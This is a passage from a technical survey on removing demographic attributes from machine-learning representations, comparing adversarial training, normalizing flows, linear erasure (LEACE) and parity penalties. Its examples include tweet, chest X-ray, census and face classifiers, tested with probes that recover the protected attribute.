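To find the source of the leakage, Elazar and Goldberg used two sentiment encoders, a leaky one trained without an adversary and a guarded one trained against five adversaries. Each encoder has a table that turns words into vectors of numbers and an LSTM that combines those vectors. They swapped these parts between the encoders and trained new attackers to predict race.

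| | Word vectors from the leaky encoder | Word vectors from the guarded encoder |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM from the leaky encoder | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| LSTM from the guarded encoder | 59.3% | 54.8% |

The LSTM made the larger difference. The guarded word vectors must still have contained plenty of information about race, since the leaky LSTM leaked slightly more with them than with its own. Adversarial training seems to have mostly changed what the LSTM passed on. (The hybrids still performed the sentiment task about as well as the originals, so the swap hadn't simply broken them.)

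Elazar and Goldberg also examined the word vectors, which are easier to inspect. They suspected that rare words stay predictive because these words appear too rarely for adversarial training to change their vectors much. They repeated the sentiment experiment with ten random seeds and collected the 946 tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers labelled the same way. The shared label was correct for 776 of them. Ten attackers guessing at random would agree this often on only about 215 of the 10,000 development tweets. Many of the correctly labelled tweets contained words such as "Naw" or "tan", which indicate race but are not the most obvious clues. The words in such tweets were significantly rarer than those in tweets that split the attackers evenly. This fits the hypothesis, but it is only a correlation, and the word vectors were the less important part of the encoder.

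They ruled out overfitting more directly. If the encoder and adversary had removed all the demographic information from the training tweets but not from new ones, an attacker trained on 90% of the training tweets and tested on the rest should have scored 50%. It scored between 58.1% for gender and 64.3% for race in the mention task, so the information was still present in the tweets the adversary had trained on.

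### An adversary chasing a moving encoder

The adversary had the same architecture and training tweets as the attacker, so it could have represented the same solution. But the attacker learned from a frozen encoder, while the adversary's encoder changed at every step. *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, by Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021), compares the adversary's actual loss with the lowest loss that an adversary of its type could reach against the current encoder. Ordinary training doesn't reach this minimum, so

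adversary's loss = lowest possible loss + shortfall

The encoder is trained to increase the adversary's loss, which it can do in two ways. It can remove information about the protected attribute, or it can keep the information and change the representation faster than the adversary can adapt. Training a new attacker on the frozen encoder closes much of the gap between the adversary's performance and the best possible, because the representation no longer changes while the attacker learns.

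A tiny example shows how this can go on indefinitely. Suppose the representation is a single number, w for one group and −w for the other. The adversary is a logistic regression with weight v, so the probability it gives to the correct group is 1/(1 + e^(−vw)). Training changes v to raise this probability and w to lower it. A small step adds cw to v and subtracts cv from w, where c is the same positive number in both cases. This moves the pair (w, v) around a circle. Half a turn looks like this:

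| Encoder's w | Adversary's v | Adversary's probability for the correct group | Fresh attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 100% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% |
| −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 100% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |

The representation reveals the group perfectly except at the instant when w is zero. The adversary learns which sign belongs to which group, then the encoder swaps the signs and the adversary has to relearn them. Over a full cycle, the adversary is right about 52% of the time. If both take larger steps at the same time, their parameters spiral outwards and the signal grows. Sadeghi and colleagues note that such training rotates strongly around its solutions and needs very small learning rates to converge. They avoid the problem by computing the best adversary with a formula.

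The coin-flip example needed an adversary too simple to detect the attribute. Here the adversary is powerful enough, and it still fails.

Elazar and Goldberg didn't test this explanation, but it fits an adversary whose accuracy fluctuates around chance. It would also explain why resetting the adversary didn't help, since the encoder keeps changing after the reset. But it can't account for every case, because the speaker adversary of Srivastava and colleagues still identified very few speakers after extra training on a frozen encoder. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) lists the adversary's limited type and its imperfect training as separate weaknesses.

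*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* trained a model to predict a mouse's age from gene activity. An adversary was trained to identify the animal's sex, the tissue, the measuring platform and the source dataset. To keep the adversary from falling behind the encoder, each training step updated the adversary five times and then updated the encoder twice against it. The adversary's loss rose and levelled off, and its predictions became less correlated with the true attributes, but a logistic regression could still recover some of the information. Logistic regression is simpler than the adversary, which had several layers, so the adversary probably didn't miss this information for lack of capacity.

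The paper's explanation is the conflict between invariance and task error, but how the final model was chosen may also have contributed. The final model was the version with the lowest error in predicting age. If an attribute helps predict age and its strength in the representation fluctuates during training, this rule would favour a version in which the attribute is strong.

### Whether the signal carries over to other people's tweets

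In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned what the attackers had learned. An attacker might use cues that indicate gender almost everywhere, such as the phrase "as a mother". It might also use quirks of one collection of tweets, or pure coincidences. Only cues of the first kind would help it with text from elsewhere.

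Barrett and colleagues repeated the mention experiments for gender and age. On the original development tweets, the attackers scored 3.9 points lower than in 2018 for gender and 2.6 points lower for age, possibly because there was less training data. They then tested the attackers on tweets by people who didn't appear in the training data, and on text from other sources.

| Test text | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary |
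|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authors, same corpus | 56.8% | 53.7% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| 100 other Twitter users | 50.9% | 52.6% | – | – |
| Another Twitter dataset | 51.6% | 50.7% | – | – |
| Blogs | 50.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

Outside the original corpus, most scores are close to chance, with or without adversarial training. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had relied on patterns specific to one sample, and that the biases would not affect the model's decisions on new samples. They also showed 28 people the tweets for which the attackers had predicted the writer's gender most confidently. Average ratings for men's and women's tweets did not differ significantly.

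This is a good reason to doubt that the 2018 gender and age attackers would work on the general public, but the same table shows that some of the signal carried over to new people. On new authors from the same corpus, both scores after adversarial training were significantly above chance. The 55.1% for age on blogs was also significantly above chance, and higher than the score without an adversary. The 52.6% for 100 other Twitter users is harder to judge. It would be far outside the range of chance if the 49,600 tweets were independent, but they come from only 100 people, and Barrett and colleagues don't mark it as significant.

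The transfer test also can't show that the representations of the new texts lack the information, because its attackers were trained on the old corpus. An attacker trained on blogs might have found different cues in the same encoder. A failed attacker doesn't establish an upper limit on the information, and Barrett and colleagues didn't measure how the model's decisions depended on gender or age, so the conclusion about those decisions goes further than the evidence.

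Barrett and colleagues also didn't retest race, which had the highest leakage in Elazar and Goldberg's 2018 paper. The 2018 attacker's 59.7% accuracy on unseen tweets is evidence that the race signal extends at least to new tweets from the same corpus. Barrett and colleagues describe their results as "orthogonal" to the 2018 paper's main point, that adversarial training doesn't always remove bias. I think their replication supports that point, because attackers still beat chance after adversarial training.

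### Race leakage with newer language models

*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) tested another adversarial method on the race-labelled tweets and reported less leakage than its baselines. The paper also found that fine-tuning an encoder on the main task without an adversary added information about the protected attribute.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) compared that method and several others on BERT, a pretrained language model, after fine-tuning it on each task. They tried several non-linear attackers and reported the highest score. With the best of the earlier methods, attackers still predicted race at 12 points above chance in the mention task and 13 in the sentiment task. Their own method penalises a statistical measure of dependence instead of an adversary's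 success, and it brought the attackers close to chance with little loss of task accuracy. So the persistent leakage doesn't mean that these tasks need race information. On unbalanced data, removing race reduced accuracy more, and the loss grew with the imbalance.

### What the scores reveal about decisions

Elazar and Goldberg infer from the leakage that text classifiers "likely condition on" demographic attributes, but their experiments don't measure this. For example, they never changed a tweet's dialect while keeping its sentiment to see whether the prediction changed. For the tweet classifiers, the answer to the first two questions is therefore yes, but the third, whether the model relies on the feature, remains open. The same is true of the mouse study.

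The task accuracies on unbalanced data alone suggest that the representations weren't invariant. If the race data, including the test tweets, had the 80–20 split from the example, the reasoning from the pneumonia example applies. With 80% positive tweets in one group and 20% in the other, the error rates on the two groups for a classifier that uses an invariant representation add up to at least 60%, so its overall accuracy can't exceed 70%. Every adversarially trained model that learned the task scored higher, from 70.5% to 76.8%.

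The accuracy results suggest that the classifiers used dialect as a clue. If a classifier made errors at the same rates for both racial groups, changing the racial mix within each sentiment class wouldn't affect its accuracy. The network without an adversary reached 67.4% accuracy on balanced data, while the network with the standard adversary reached 76.8% on unbalanced data. The most likely reason for the gap is that the network with the adversary still used race-linked language, which predicts sentiment only in the unbalanced data. But the two networks were trained on different tweets, and a proper test would change the tweets' dialect directly.

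Even completely removing the attribute would guarantee less than Elazar and Goldberg claim. They state in their appendix that, on balanced data, a representation ensures demographic parity and equalised odds if no attacker can recover the attribute from it. Only demographic parity follows. Suppose a representation contains the correct label for one group and a coin flip for the other. It has the same distribution in both groups, so no attacker can identify the group with more than 50% accuracy. But a classifier that copies it violates equalised odds, because it is always right about the first group and right only half the time about the second.

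## Chest X-ray and tabular models with sex and race removed

A representation can have the same distribution in two groups and still lead to very different error rates, as the example with copied labels and coin flips showed. Parikh and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the goal of invariance training itself. They removed sex or race from models of census, credit, crime and X-ray data and measured how the models' decisions changed. They mostly used a method that can come much closer to complete removal than gradient reversal.

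### Marginal and class-conditional invariance

*Marginal invariance* is invariance as defined earlier, with the same distribution of representations in every group. *Class-conditional invariance* requires a match only among people with the same true label y:

p(z | y, a) = p(z | y)

Sick men and sick women must then have the same distribution of representations, and so must healthy men and healthy women. The overall distributions for men and women can still differ, because a larger share of one group may be sick.

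We have seen that marginal invariance ensures demographic parity. Applying the same argument separately to the sick and the healthy shows that class-conditional invariance ensures equalised odds, meaning that true-positive rates are equal across groups and so are false-positive rates.

As in the pneumonia example, parity forces errors when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people with a positive true label. Call the base rates π₀ and π₁, the error rates e₀ and e₁, and the shared rate of positive decisions r. Within a group, the share of positive decisions can differ from the share of positive labels only if some decisions are wrong, so |r − π₀| ≤ e₀ and |r − π₁| ≤ e₁. Going from π₀ to r and then to π₁ can't be shorter than going directly, so

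e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

In one version of the Dutch census data that Parikh and colleagues used, 20% of women and 62% of men have a high-level occupation. Under parity, which requires selecting the same share of each group, the error rates for women and men must add up to at least 0.42. Suppose a classifier ranks everyone perfectly and selects 40 out of every 100 people in each group. It selects all 20 women with high-level occupations, but also 20 women without them. Among men, it selects 40 of the 62 with high-level occupations and misses 22. If it instead selects 20 out of every 100 people in each group, it makes no errors on women and 42 on men.

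Even with this perfect ranking, selecting 40 people per group violates equalised odds, because the true-positive rate is 100% for women and 65% for men. When base rates differ, parity and equalised odds can both hold only if the classifier selects people with positive and negative labels equally often, which makes it useless for predicting the label.

### Normalizing flows and a limit on every attacker

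An adversary's failure doesn't set an upper limit on how well a better attacker could do. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev get such a limit by restricting the encoder to normalizing flows, which are invertible functions, so each representation comes from exactly one input. If the developers know the probability density of the inputs, they can calculate the density of the representations by correcting for how much the flow stretches the space around each point. The method trains one flow for each group so that the two flows produce matching distributions.

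The best possible attacker guesses whichever group makes the observed representation more common. Suppose an attacker answers "group 1" for a share s₁ of group 1 and a share s₀ of group 0. With groups of equal size, its accuracy is (1 + s₁ − s₀)/2. If Δ is the largest difference s₁ − s₀ that any attacker could achieve, then

accuracy of any attacker ≤ (1 + Δ)/2

Δ doesn't change smoothly as the flows change, so training minimises a smooth measure of the difference between the distributions. When this measure is small, Δ is also small.

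Balunović and colleagues compared the flows with adversarial training on a toy problem. One group's points cluster around (3, 3) and (−3, 3), the other group's around (3, −3) and (−3, −3), and the correct label is 1 when both coordinates have the same sign. An encoder can solve the problem by flipping both signs for the second group. The groups then coincide, and the sign of the first coordinate gives the label. Adversarial training, run with 100 random seeds, rarely produced a representation that fully hid the group, whereas the flows reliably did. Both groups have the same base rate and a perfect encoder exists, so a conflict between invariance and accuracy can't explain why adversarial training failed.

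On the US census income data, the adversarial method MaxEnt-ARL limited attackers of the type used in training to 50.0% accuracy at predicting the protected attribute. An attacker reached 85.2% after a simple preprocessing step of the kind Gupta and colleagues proposed. For the flows, the calculated limit on attacker accuracy was 61.1%, and the attacker that Balunović and colleagues trained reached 59.6%. The flows had a task accuracy of 84.4%, compared with 85.9% for MaxEnt-ARL.

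The guarantee depends on knowing how common each input is, which developers have to estimate from data. If the estimates are inaccurate, the true Δ can be higher than the calculated one, and usually nobody can compute by how much. The attacker's score suggests that the estimates were good enough for this census data, but estimating a density for images is much harder.

A less obvious drawback is that the encoder needs each person's group as an input to choose the right flow. Two people with identical census answers but different recorded sexes can therefore get different representations, and so different decisions. In the toy problem, too, the encoder can hide the group only because it takes the group as an input. The encoder relies on the attribute by construction, although anyone who reads the design can see this.

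### Results on tabular data and X-rays

Parikh and colleagues trained marginal and class-conditional versions of these flows on five tabular datasets. Three had sex as the protected attribute, and the tasks were to predict income in the US census data, occupation in the Dutch census and loan default in Taiwan. In the other two, the attribute concerned race, and the tasks were to predict violent crime rates in communities and reoffending in the COMPAS data. They used four versions of each dataset: one with natural base rates, one with equal base rates, and two in which they removed 50% or 75% of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. With three random seeds and 30 settings for each version, this made 1,800 runs.

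In another 60 runs, models learned to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) from chest X-rays, with sex as the protected attribute. After training, Parikh and colleagues fitted several kinds of probe, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and neural networks, on examples reserved for the probes. They report the strongest probe's AUROC on test data; an AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

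The table gives results for the data with half of the women's positive examples removed. The "same label" column shows how well a probe could tell men from women among people with the same true label.

| Data and training | Task AUROC | Probe for sex | Probe for sex, same label | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, no constraint | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
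| Dutch census, marginal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch census, class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Edema, no constraint | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Edema, marginal | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Edema, class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In the Dutch data, marginal invariance almost eliminated the parity gap but made the equalised-odds gap six times as large. The model also overestimated women's chance of a high-level occupation by 22 percentage points on average and underestimated men's by the same amount.

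Marginal invariance increased the equalised-odds gap in four of the five tabular datasets, but decreased it for COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. A decrease is possible even though perfect parity rules out perfect equalised odds, because an unconstrained model may be further from equalised odds than a constrained one. In the edema test data, the base rates were also closer together, at 21% for women and 31% for men.

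The bound explains only part of the lost accuracy. At natural base rates, it requires the two Dutch error rates to add up to at least about 0.3, but the marginal model's errors added up to 0.70. In the data with half of the positives removed, Parikh and colleagues also matched only the distributions of the final scores. This gave a parity gap of 0.01 and a task AUROC of 0.81, reducing AUROC by less than half as much as matching the representations did. A likely reason for the larger drop is how the flows handle categorical data. At the strongest setting, they rank each group's possible combinations of answers by frequency and give combinations with the same rank the same code. A woman and a man can therefore share a code even if their answers point to different occupations.

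Marginal invariance also fails if the base rates later change, because each group's distribution is a mixture of people with positive and negative labels, and the proportions shift. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with 75% of one group's positives removed. The marginal model's parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. The class-conditional model's equalised-odds gap was 0.05 before the change and 0.03 after.

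### Information that appears once the label is known

The marginal Dutch model comes as close to completely removing sex as any case so far. According to the estimated densities, no attacker could tell men from women with more than about 51% accuracy. But among people with the same true label, a probe for sex scored 0.79, slightly higher than before training.

A variant of the coin-flip example shows how this happens. Suppose the attribute and the true label are two independent coin flips, and the representation is their exclusive-or. The representation alone gives no information about the attribute, but anyone who also knows the label can work it out exactly. Hospitals and lenders often know the label, or learn it later when a diagnosis is confirmed or a borrower defaults. Whether another tester can recover a feature therefore depends on what else the tester knows.

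### Linear erasure by formula

Developers can also compute the removal of group information directly, without an adversary. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear classifiers can predict group membership no better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average representation. Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average point. With a convex loss, such as log loss, replacing a group's varied outputs with their average can't increase the group's average loss. If the groups' average representations are equal, this average output is the same for every group, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier.

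The method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the group averages equal. It rescales the representation so that every direction has the same variance, removes the direction that joins the two group averages, and reverses the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, this removes one dimension out of hundreds. No other linear edit does this with a smaller average squared change.

This protects only against linear classifiers. In the original coin-flip example, each bit averages ½ whether the attribute is 0 or 1, so the group averages are already equal and LEACE would change nothing.

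Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. The typical difference between men's and women's true-positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but also raised the difference to 0.158.

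This is some of the best evidence on reliance so far, because the experiment altered the feature and the decisions changed. The removed direction may also have carried information about professions, so gender may not explain the whole change. After refitting, the classifier recovered about two-thirds of the lost disparity from the remaining information. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the attribute non-linearly. They conjecture that stopping every non-linear attacker without damaging the rest of the data is intractable in general.

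Even a later layer that looks linear can get around the protection. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) give an example with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, where opposite quadrants share the same attribute. The attribute is again an exclusive-or, so logistic regression can't detect it. But a classifier with four categories can identify the quadrant. It computes a linear weighted sum for each category and then picks the highest, which is a nonlinear step. A second logistic regression that sees only the chosen category can then recover the attribute.

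Ravfogel and colleagues prove, for a simplified family of classifiers, that the decisions of a later classifier with only two categories leak no more than the protected representation does. They tested the multiclass case on biographies after removing gender with another linear method. They trained two linear classifiers together, one to sort the biographies into categories and one to guess gender from the category alone. Four to eight categories were enough to recover almost all of the gender information. They optimized these categories to reveal gender, so the experiment shows how much a multiclass classifier can leak, but an ordinary profession classifier may leak much less.

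### Chest tubes and a reversed bias

Different base rates also cause problems for linear erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to representations of 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the protected attribute was whether the image showed a chest tube, a sign that the patient had been treated. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one.

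If a linear score rises by d when a patient has a pneumothorax and depends on nothing else, its average is (0.88 − 0.11) × d = 0.77d higher for patients with a tube. LEACE makes the two averages equal, so a linear score that still detects pneumothorax has to offset this difference. It can do this by scoring patients with a tube 0.77d lower than patients without one who have the same diagnosis. This score passes a test for the tube even though it depends on the tube. He and colleagues prove more generally that when the task and the attribute are associated, no useful linear score can have equal averages for the two groups both overall and within each diagnosis.

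The X-rays showed the predicted effect. After erasure, a linear classifier's AUROC for telling a pneumothorax with a tube from an image with neither fell from 0.95 to 0.61. For a pneumothorax without a tube, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81, so treated patients went from being easier to diagnose than untreated patients to being harder. Overall, the linear classifier's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897.

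After erasure, attackers also given the diagnosis could still distinguish patients with a tube from those without one among patients with the same diagnosis, scoring 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. Two common checks missed this remaining information. A linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new patients, the stronger attackers scored 0.804, which looked harmless because the diagnosis alone would give 0.886.

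He and colleagues also tried removing the difference between the averages separately within each diagnosis. This brought the linear classifier's score back up to 0.865, but attackers who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.767.

### A comparison of 51 configurations

Parikh and colleagues had first tried gradient reversal on the X-rays, at eight penalty strengths with five seeds each. It removed hardly any information about sex. In their edema results, a probe for sex still scored 0.95, although the parity gap was only 0.07 and the equalised-odds gap 0.03. Small gaps are therefore weak evidence of removal, since a network can also use group information to make its decisions more equal across groups.

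They then compared 51 configurations of various methods on edema at natural base rates. The table shows most of them. A configuration passed if the strongest probe stayed close to chance.

| Method | Task AUROC | Strongest probe for sex | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.840 | 0.961 | 0 of 1 |
| LEACE | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 | 0 of 2 |
| LEACE on random non-linear features | 0.818–0.836 | 0.831–0.905 | 0 of 3 |
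| Normalizing flows | 0.771–0.838 | 0.561–0.854 | 0 of 6 |
| Penalties on statistical dependence (MMD, HSIC) | 0.774–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 | 2 of 10 |
| Several adversaries at once | 0.812–0.828 | 0.521–0.771 | 1 of 3 |
| Noisy compressed representation | 0.804–0.806 | 0.502–0.536 | 3 of 3 |
| Obliviator | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 | 3 of 3 |
| Release of a score only, computed without sex | 0.825–0.829 | 0.510–0.512 | 3 of 3 |
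| Release of a score only, computed with sex | 0.836–0.837 | 0.513–0.517 | 3 of 3 |

When LEACE was applied to random non-linear features, linear probes scored close to chance, while non-linear probes scored at least 0.83. This is the clearest case of one kind of probe missing what another finds. Akbari and colleagues, who developed Obliviator, explain that such hybrids map the data into a richer set of features and then erase linearly. This protects against linear attackers using those features, but not against attackers that combine them non-linearly.

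Sixteen configurations passed, including a control that gave every patient the same output. Among the penalties on dependence, only the settings that reduced the representation to two numbers passed. The strongest set of adversaries passed on the test data but failed on the development data. The noisy representations passed when the attacker saw one noisy copy of each patient's data but failed when it could use several, because averaging the copies cancels the noise. The score computed with sex had a similar weakness. The score computed without sex still passed under repeated release, but the network behind it was unchanged and still contained the information. Obliviator hid sex from every probe but lowered task AUROC by 8 or 9 points.

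With only one training seed, small differences between methods mean little, but the gap between linear and non-linear probes is too large to dismiss for that reason. The flows may do better or worse on another dataset, and Parikh and colleagues warn against reading the table as a general ranking.

### Whether developers should want complete removal

Parikh and colleagues mainly object that a model isn't unfair just because group information can be recovered from it. When disease rates differ between groups, even a perfect diagnosis reveals something about a patient's group, and a model can remove that information only by getting some diagnoses wrong. They also suggest that adversarial training may have helped in earlier fairness studies because it only discouraged the model from encoding group information too strongly and failed to remove it.

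They recommend keeping only as much group information as accurate and fair prediction needs, which is less than ordinary models encode. Sex could be predicted from their unconstrained X-ray models with an AUROC of 0.98 even among patients with the same diagnosis, so differences in disease rates can't be the reason. Class-conditional invariance cut this to about 0.6 and lowered task AUROC by roughly one point.

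The evidence for class-conditional invariance is less clear on the tabular data. In the main results, the method reduced the equalised-odds gap in four of the five datasets, and on US census income the gap fell from 0.28 to 0.08. But in a separate listing of individual runs, the class-conditional models had gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 on that dataset, so the benefit may depend heavily on the settings.

The objection also assumes that the labels are right. If doctors miss a disease more often in women, a model with equal error rates on the recorded diagnoses will also miss it more often in women. Someone who distrusts the labels may reasonably prefer parity, even if the predictions then match the labels less often. Class-conditional invariance can also discard medical information. If women with a disease tend to have more severe cases than men with it, matching the two groups can give different severities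 the same code.

The objection holds against anyone who treats a probe score as proof of discrimination. But Parikh and colleagues point out that altering a patient's sex to test for reliance is hard even to define, because the change may also affect the patient's anatomy and how the disease appears. They don't attempt this test, so their experiments leave the third question open for the X-ray models.

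## Classifiers constrained to give groups equal outcomes

Gradient reversal, normalizing flows and linear erasure act on the representation. Developers who care only about decisions can instead penalise the difference in positive decision rates between groups. A network can reduce this difference by inferring each person's group. In the main experiment below, a stronger penalty made the protected attribute easier to recover from the representation, whereas stronger adversarial training usually makes it harder.

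### Why knowing the group helps

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017), Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley studied methods that use the protected attribute during training but withhold it from the finished model. Such methods seem to satisfy two demands, because the finished model never receives anyone's sex as an input but still selects men and women at similar rates.

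The most accurate way to equalise the rates is to use a separate threshold for each group. Let p be the probability that a person's true label is positive, given everything known about them, including their group. A positive decision is correct with probability p and a negative one with probability 1 − p, so changing a rejection to an acceptance changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2p − 1. Accepting someone with p = 0.45 lowers that number by 0.1, and accepting someone with p = 0.2 lowers it by 0.6. Whatever share of a group is accepted, accuracy is therefore highest when the people accepted are those with the highest p, which means setting a threshold on p for that group. Lipton and colleagues prove this for exact demographic parity and for looser versions that limit the difference or the ratio between the rates.

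A model that doesn't receive the attribute can apply the same rule if its other inputs reveal the group. Suppose the rule f(x, z) uses the inputs x and the group z, and z = g(x) for some function g. Then f(x, g(x)) makes the same decisions and needs only x. Lipton and colleagues argue that this version should be no less legally suspect than the original.

Inputs usually reveal the group only in part. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, characterise the most accurate rule in that situation. Let η(x) be the probability of a positive label given the inputs alone. Without a constraint, the best rule accepts everyone for whom η(x) is at least ½. Under demographic parity, it accepts a person when

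η(x) ≥ ½ + κΔ(x), where Δ(x) = P(group 1 | x)/p₁ − P(group 2 | x)/p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population, and κ is whatever number makes the acceptance rates equal. With groups of equal size and κ = 0.05, the thresholds are:

| Probability that the person is in group 1 | Δ(x) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10% | −1.6 | 0.42 |
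| 0% | −2 | 0.40 |

So the best rule estimates the group and adjusts the threshold accordingly.

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) extends the result from a strict constraint to a penalty of strength λ, for models that predict a quantity such as a salary or a grade. With one of the paper's two penalties, the solution pairs people who look more like members of one group with people who look more like members of the other, and moves their predictions towards each other. Suppose a pair has predictions of 70 and 50, the groups are equally large, and λ is 0.25. If the inputs identify each person's group with certainty, the predictions become 65 and 55. If each person's correct group is only 60% likely given the inputs, the predictions become about 68 and 52. The predictions therefore depend on the estimate of each person's group even when the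 penalty is weak.

### A hiring model that rewards long hair

These theorems describe the best possible rule, which a trained model may not find. To see what one existing method does in practice, Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women. The men had 11 years of work experience on average and the women 5. Past employers had looked only at experience. They hired about 5% of applicants with 9 years, 88% of those with 11 and 99% of those with 12, which works out at roughly 54% of the men and 15% of the women. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. (The formulas as printed give the longer hair to the more experienced group. This must be a slip, because the description and the plot have it the other way round.)

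They trained a classifier on 70% of the applicants, with experience and hair length as its inputs. The training method limited the correlation between sex and the classifier's score. On the other 30%, the classifier hired women at a slightly higher rate than men. It did this by requiring fewer years of experience from applicants with longer hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old employers would have hired, because their hair was short. It also hired several long-haired men who would not have qualified on experience alone.

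Because the model has only two inputs, the decision boundary shows without a probe that a change in hair length can change the outcome, and hair length matters only because it indicates sex. The training constraint measured an association between sex and the score, and that association had almost disappeared. The case therefore meets the definition of concealment, although the model relies on apparent sex and treats a short-haired woman much as it treats a man.

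Using separate thresholds would have meant hiring the most experienced women and the most experienced men. Divol and Gaucher prove that any scoring rule that satisfies demographic parity without access to group membership must change the order of people within groups, provided that the original predictions violate parity and that nobody's inputs reveal their group for certain. If a rule gave both groups the same distribution of scores and kept the original order within each group, every new score would correspond to one original prediction. That prediction would have to be the same in both groups, because people from either group can have the same inputs. The original predictions would then also have the same distribution in both groups, which contradicts the assumption that they violate parity.

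Lipton and colleagues found the same reshuffling in real applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. Reviewers had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers added discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They trained the constrained classifier on half of about 9,000 applications and tested it on the rest. It rejected 43 students whom an unconstrained classifier admitted. Five of them were women whose other characteristics were more typical of the male applicants.

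*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) explains that the classifier used subfields as a proxy for gender. It favoured applicants in fields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in fields such as machine learning. The correction therefore disadvantaged women in the fields where women were most underrepresented.

The constrained classifier also narrowed the gap only slightly, raising the women's admission rate from 71.4% of the men's to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds for men and women reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and almost 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than one percentage point. One reason may be that the other inputs revealed little about gender. A classifier trained to predict gender from them had an AUROC of only 0.59.

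### Face classifiers with a parity penalty

A photograph of a face usually reveals gender, so a network that reads faces is much closer to the case where z = g(x). Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, ran their main experiments on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling", "young" and "attractive". They chose nine of these labels and used every combination of one as the target and another as the protected attribute, 72 pairs in all. For each pair they trained ResNet50, a standard image network, at 12 penalty strengths from 0 to 30, to minimise

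task loss + λ × (average predicted probability in one group − average in the other)²

They then froze each network and trained a probe, a logistic regression, to predict the protected attribute from the network's last layer, a list of 2,048 numbers. In 71 of the 72 pairs, the probe's accuracy tended to rise with λ, and in 62 of them the trend was statistically significant. The one negative trend could easily have arisen by chance. When the target was "attractive" and the protected attribute was gender, the probe's accuracy rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

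A likely reason is that the network's decision is a weighted sum of the numbers in its last layer. The sum can only apply different thresholds to men and women if it includes something close to an indicator of gender, so the penalty pushes the earlier layers to supply one. This makes gender available to the part of the network that makes the decision, without necessarily increasing the total amount of information about gender. The photographs already showed gender, and the unconstrained network may have held some of that information in a form that logistic regression can't decode.

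Lohaus and colleagues found similar trends with a smaller network and with another face dataset labeled by race. Results were significant less often when they penalized the absolute difference instead of the squared difference. They also tried *massaging*, which changes the training labels of people near the decision boundary until both groups have similar shares of positive labels, then trains the network without a penalty. The attribute again became easier to recover, so the effect doesn't depend on this penalty.

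### Merging two heads into one

A probe can't show whether the network uses gender in its decisions. To investigate this, Lohaus and colleagues built a second network that uses it by design. It has two *heads*, each a weighted sum of the same last-layer representation z(x):

f(x) = w_f·z(x) + b_f predicts the target, and g(x) = w_g·z(x) + b_g predicts the protected attribute

They trained both heads together, with a squared loss for g so that its output stays close to 0 for one group and 1 for the other. Then they combined them:

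F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

F is positive when f(x) exceeds −a₂ for a person with g = 0, and when it exceeds −a₁ − a₂ for a person with g = 1. Suppose g is 1 for men, a₁ is 2 and a₂ is −1. Women then need a task score above 1 (a predicted probability above 73%), while men need a score above −1 (a probability above 27%).

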